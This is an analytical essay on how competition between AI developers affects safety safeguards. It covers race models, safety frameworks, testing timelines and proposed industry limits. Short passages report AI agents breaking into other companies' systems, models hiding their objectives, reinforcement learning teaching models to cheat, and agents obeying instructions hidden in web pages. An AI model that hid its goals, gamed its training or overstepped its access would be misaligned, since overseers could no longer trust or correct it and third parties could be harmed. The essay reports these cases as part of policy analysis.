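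## Does competition weaken or strengthen safeguards?

Customers have rarely rewarded or punished developers for safety, so a developer's safeguards depend largely on its own leaders, governments and what its rivals do. Competition most weakens safeguards that take time, such as long testing before a release. It does less damage to safeguards that customers want for themselves, and has sometimes improved them.

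### A race between two teams

The best-known model of such a race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is

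c − s

and the highest score wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, e and µ both equal 1, and neither team knows its own or the other's capability. A team that lowers its safety level, s, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01. Each extra win is worth s to the team, so it gains 0.01 × s. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss balance when s is 0.5, so both teams choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.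 Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had chosen complete safety.

For n teams the same reasoning gives

s = µ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster in this example and in three variations, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
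| Two hostile teams (e = 1, µ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five hostile teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half as hostile (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two hostile teams, wider range of capability (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more hostility between them usually make a disaster more likely. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning. Then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

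A race can become more dangerous when the teams know each other's capabilities. If two hostile teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 and both know it, the stronger team can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without falling behind, because a rival without any precautions would score 0.4. The chance of disaster is then 70 percent, and it would be higher in a closer race. On this view, public benchmark scores could make the race between AI laboratories more dangerous by showing them how close they are.

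The model assumes that the teams race only once and that second place earns nothing. But OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion, even though it was behind Anthropic's. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, and a team in it can't change its mind after seeing what a rival does.

One experiment supports the idea that close competition encourages risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's last move. A game is a weak guide to how a company with thousands of staff behaves, but the result suggests that a laboratory may be most tempted to cut corners just after a rival has overtaken it.

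### When caution pays

Drug companies also compete to be first, yet they don't usually skip safety trials. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, attribute this to the consequences of making an unsafe drug. Regulators can keep it off the market, patients can sue and doctors can stop prescribing it. These pressures stop competition from pushing safety in an established industry below a minimum level.

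The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, argue that the same pressures exist in AI but are weaker. The market rewards caution only if a company and its customers know how safe its product is, and the customers are willing to pay more for a safer one. But AI developers can't always predict how their own models will fail, so a company may cut precautions without realizing they are useful. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules may move to another. Courts act only after harm has occurred, which may be too late if models improve very quickly.

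The argument that competition causes a race to the bottom on safety depends on an advantage for whoever arrives first. Without that advantage, laboratories have less reason to hurry, and such a race is less likely. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its work. Open-weight developers partly follow this strategy. But the frontier laboratories behave as though being first matters, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice.

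The paper also lists conditions that help competitors stay careful together: they trust each other, they gain a lot from shared caution, none gains much by cheating or loses much if another cheats, and all suffer if everyone is careless. Frontier laboratories probably meet the last condition best, since a disaster at one could bring severe regulation for all. They meet the condition about cheating much less well, because a laboratory that secretly trained a stronger model during a joint slowdown could take its rivals' customers afterward.

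### When firms slow down out of self-interest

More recent theory shows that profit-seeking companies can restrain themselves if they have enough to lose. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

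Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced, and that safety research can keep up with 40 percent of full speed. If both slow down to match it, their profits grow by only 4 percent a year. In the model, slowing down together is still better for both than racing together if

disaster risk from racing > (1 − 0.4) × 10 percent = 6 percent a year

where the risk is averaged in a way that takes account of its growth over time. Whether each firm keeps to the slower pace also depends on how much it could gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms always race when the risk is low and that racing is unstable when it is high. In between, either outcome can last, so two firms may race only because each expects the other to.

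It is unclear which case describes the real laboratories. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 1 to 3 percent a year. With the invented numbers above, a company that accepted his estimate and cared only about profit would still do better in a race. Companies in the model also have no reason to prevent harm that they would survive, such as a criminal's attack on a hospital.

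The new model reverses the earlier result about knowledge. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a joint slowdown is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a large lead before its rival notices. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, teams choose once, so they use knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. In the new model, firms can respond to each other, so knowledge discourages cheating. Real laboratories decide again every few months, which makes the newer model more realistic on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly keep strong models inside their companies, and hidden progress of this kind makes restraint difficult.

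*Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers firms that can't easily start again after stopping. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if its rival does. If they can't observe each other well, each may keep going, hoping the other will stop first.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much one company could achieve alone. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory in the model divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

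| | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down sharply, two respond as they like | | 57% |
| All three follow a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

One careful laboratory achieves only about a quarter of what a rule for all laboratories would. Its rivals also slow down, cutting the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, because they have less to fear from a slower competitor.

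Under a common rule, a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the total danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is just enough to make up for getting the profits later. A racing laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it requires a reduction of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points. The fear of losing the market to a rival adds another 7.5 points, so the laboratory refuses a month's delay unless it lowers the danger by about 8.3 points.

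These figures describe a hypothetical scenario. The 75 percent comes from another group's worked example, and Gan chose the strength of commercial rivalry so that laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. With a starting risk of 25 percent, a common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4 percent, but the absolute benefit is much smaller. The model also assumes that companies earn nothing from customers along the way, which probably makes a slowdown look cheaper than it would be for a company with Anthropic's computing bills.

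### What developers promise to do if rivals are careless

The leading developers have written similar worries about rivals into their safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangerous abilities require which safeguards.

| Developer and date | What the policy allows if others are less careful | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It "may adjust our requirements" | It must announce the change, judge that it adds little risk and stay "more protective" than the rival |
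| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | None in that sentence |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It no longer promises to pause | It publishes safety goals and regular risk reports |

OpenAI's clause limits how far its safeguards can fall, but the limit depends on the least careful rival. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attacks and a rival releases an equally dangerous model whose safeguards stop 30 percent, OpenAI could in principle lower its own to 31 percent. The requirement that the change add little risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether a change meets it. If every developer had the same clause, none of them could be the first to lower its safeguards. But SpaceXAI or an open-weight developer could still go first.

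Anthropic changed the most. Its earlier policies committed it to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, but they already allowed it to lower some safeguards if a rival reached the same danger level without those safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* explains. It also turned some safeguards into "industry-wide recommendations". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

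Kaplan argues, as in Gan's model, that if a careful developer stops, companies with weaker safeguards will build the leading models. The research group GovAI largely agreed, and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protection. But a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would apply when pausing was expensive. Anthropic dropped the promise the same month it raised $30 billion. That money could have paid for a pause, but the funding round also brought in investors who expected growth.

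According to TIME, Anthropic promises in its new policy to delay development if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Requiring the company to be ahead is sensible, since it could then slow down without immediately losing its position. But the same leaders decide whether both conditions hold.

A few months later, just after it first filed to go public, Anthropic published a report in favor of keeping the option to slow down. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the company would pause only if its rivals at the frontier verifiably did the same. In Gan's terms, Anthropic supports the common rule and declines to act alone. Such a pause would be hard to verify because nobody outside a laboratory can currently confirm that it has stopped training.

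### Shorter tests and late reports

Competitive pressure shows most clearly in release schedules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models for dangers, compared with several months for GPT-4. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had discovered some dangerous abilities only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had automated part of the work and struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

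Both views could be right. Software can run a thousand standard tests overnight, but it can't replace a specialist who needs weeks to think of a new attack. Shorter testing is therefore most likely to miss the dangers that nobody has anticipated.

Some developers also released models without publishing a safety report at the time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, explaining that the early version was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it didn't consider the model a frontier one. xAI released Grok 4 in July and didn't publish a report on it until August. A late report doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests, but early customers had to adopt the model without seeing the results.

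There is also evidence of restraint. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The pause risked letting rivals get ahead, but it came after OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, when regulators might have forced the company to act anyway. OpenAI still gained business customers that month. However, the pause applied to unfinished models, so any loss of customers would show up only when those models were released later than planned.

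### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's share-offering documents of October 2026 are the fullest account of how a frontier laboratory sees the trade-off between competition and safeguards. Mowshowitz concludes from them that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own. It will let outside assessors work inside the company, but expects any further measures to apply to the whole industry.

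Anthropic's business plan depends on speed. The company tells investors that it needs to automate its research to survive, and that this could make its safety work less reliable. By Mowshowitz's account, it intends to use its models to build better models, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This kind of progress is the most dangerous in the race models. Anthropic also warns that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research. According to Nolan, it adds that misbehavior by a model could undermine that work and that models have become better at hiding their objectives. Its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

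It is hard to judge a company's character from a filing like this, because it lists even unlikely risks while executives also want investors to see an ordinary growing business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic understates both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic's spokesperson sounded more cautious a month later, saying the company might slow down even if doing so hurt it. Ordinary shareholders could do little about that, since the founders control most votes.

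In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company describes harms to the public mainly as possible costs to itself. Almost 30 percent of the filing is about risk, but it never mentions that workers may lose skills by relying on AI. Chakravorti proposes a second document on risks to everyone else, which would suit the legal duty to outsiders that Anthropic describes in its filing. But if only one developer published such a document, it would give material to people who want to sue it.

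### A safeguard that annoyed customers

Buyers openly resisted one of Anthropic's safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all requests and answers for 30 days. Such records help a developer catch misuse that no single message would reveal, such as an attack split into many harmless-looking requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule also covered customers who used the models through other companies' platforms, and overrode existing agreements not to keep any data.

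Many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have left its secret questions on Anthropic's servers. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its data retention rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also discusses the issue on page 49 of its filing.

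Anthropic almost certainly lost some sales because of the rule, but it is hard to say how many. Fable 5's price and its forced absence until July also deterred buyers, and most of those who passed over it chose another Claude model and so kept paying Anthropic.

On September 2, Anthropic announced that it was dropping its data retention rule. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes this to pushback from businesses and notes that OpenAI had already adopted zero retention. Anthropic is replacing the rule with a system that should eventually combine the privacy of zero retention with protection against misuse.

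Competition may have either weakened or improved this safeguard. If the new system detects as many attacks as Anthropic could detect using the old records, customers will have forced Anthropic to find a better method. If it detects fewer, customers will have gained privacy at the expense of other people's safety. Anthropic has published few technical details, so outsiders can't yet tell which has happened. The customers' interest in privacy was legitimate, since a hospital has good reason not to leave patients' records with a supplier for a month.

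### Safeguards that competition has not removed

Moonshot, one of the Chinese developers with the most to gain from higher scores, gave some up. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal cost Moonshot

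(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17 percent

of the improvement it would otherwise have made.

The choice is more impressive because Kimi is an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads it can remove a safeguard that only tells the model to refuse, but teaching it what it never learned is harder. The choice also hurt some honest customers, who use hacking skills to test their own systems. Kimi still led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index in early December. But a model that scores 81 percent is a much better hacker than the one it replaced, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability without reversing it.

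Businesses also pay for reliability, so a developer can win customers with an agent that doesn't delete files by mistake or obey instructions hidden in a web page. This may protect third parties a little too, since an agent that resists hidden instructions is harder to turn against them.

Competition hasn't removed all the safeguards that customers never see. The safeguards that held in FAR.AI's tests were those of Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies under the most pressure to keep business customers. Grok's failed, although SpaceXAI had fewer such customers to lose. These results don't show that competition made the stronger safeguards possible, since the two leaders also have more money and safety staff. But they count against the prediction that the fiercest competitors will be the least careful.

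### Agreeing on a limit

If no company will slow down alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to agree to slow down together. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to develop new capabilities more slowly so that safety research could catch up, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX soon said they agreed.

The first agreement to follow was an accord that the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed at the White House on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord doesn't address speed and carries no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

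Gan calculates that such an accord could lower the risk but not slow the race. In the model, if every laboratory raises the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the laboratories didn't respond by putting more of their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common speed limit, the chance falls to 4 percent.

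In November, OpenAI's leaders Altman and Brockman went further, proposing that laboratories agree on a series of limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The laboratories would need a common measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

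The measure is perplexity, which tests how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its loss is the average of −log p, and

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief reports that the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

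Perplexity has advantages as a yardstick. A laboratory can calculate it with little computation before a model can do anything useful or dangerous, and it has tracked general ability fairly smoothly for years. A limit based on perplexity could therefore take effect early in training, before the laboratory has spent much on the model.

Kaplan replied on December 4 that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. Each laboratory tests on its own code, so one company's 0.76 isn't comparable with another's. It would also be easy to pass the test by accident or design. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.74 on ordinary code and 0.90 on unusual code. If a fifth of the test is unusual code, the result is

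0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77

and a model that has passed a limit of 0.76 appears not to have reached it.

A shared secret test could fix that problem but not Kaplan's other one. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses any capability the model gains from that training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". The warning is plausible because employees at both companies say that reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat.

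Kaplan's objections are a good reason to add other measures, but a poor reason to have no limit. He suggested that assessors inside the laboratories could help. Having them matters more than which measure is chosen, because neither of OpenAI's essays proposes that anyone outside the companies check the results. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress causes restraint to break down, and progress stays hidden if each company measures in private whether it is within the limit.

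### Would an agreement be legal?

Competition law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. If the largest AI companies agreed not to sell models above a certain level of capability, customers would lose access to better products, and a court might treat the agreement much like one among carmakers not to build faster cars.

Good intentions are a weak legal defense for agreements that limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. Their professional society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be too dangerous. European law is also strict about agreements that limit competition on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning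 diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

That European case also shows why regulators are suspicious. The carmakers cooperated to do less for the public, and AI companies could use safety meetings to do the same. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield answer that companies can agree on a minimum level of safety and still compete on everything else. The law should protect price wars because they help customers, even though they hurt companies, but a race to the bottom on safety can hurt both.

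US law leaves some room for this distinction. For certain research ventures and work on technical standards, courts weigh the benefits of cooperation against the harm to competition rather than automatically condemning the agreement. Gan thinks safety standards and limits on the pace of research deserve different treatment from agreements on prices. A shared test for dangerous capabilities would probably fit within those rules. A ceiling on what companies may build would be legally risky because it is much closer to an agreement to limit output. The safest legal option is for a government to impose the limit or explicitly permit it.

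Critics fear that a government would protect the largest companies instead. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety laws without shielding leading developers from competition. The concern is well founded for audits and paperwork. A requirement that costs $10 million a year would use up less than two hours of Anthropic's revenue but could put a small start-up out of business. The concern applies less to a limit on capability, which would hold back the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up.
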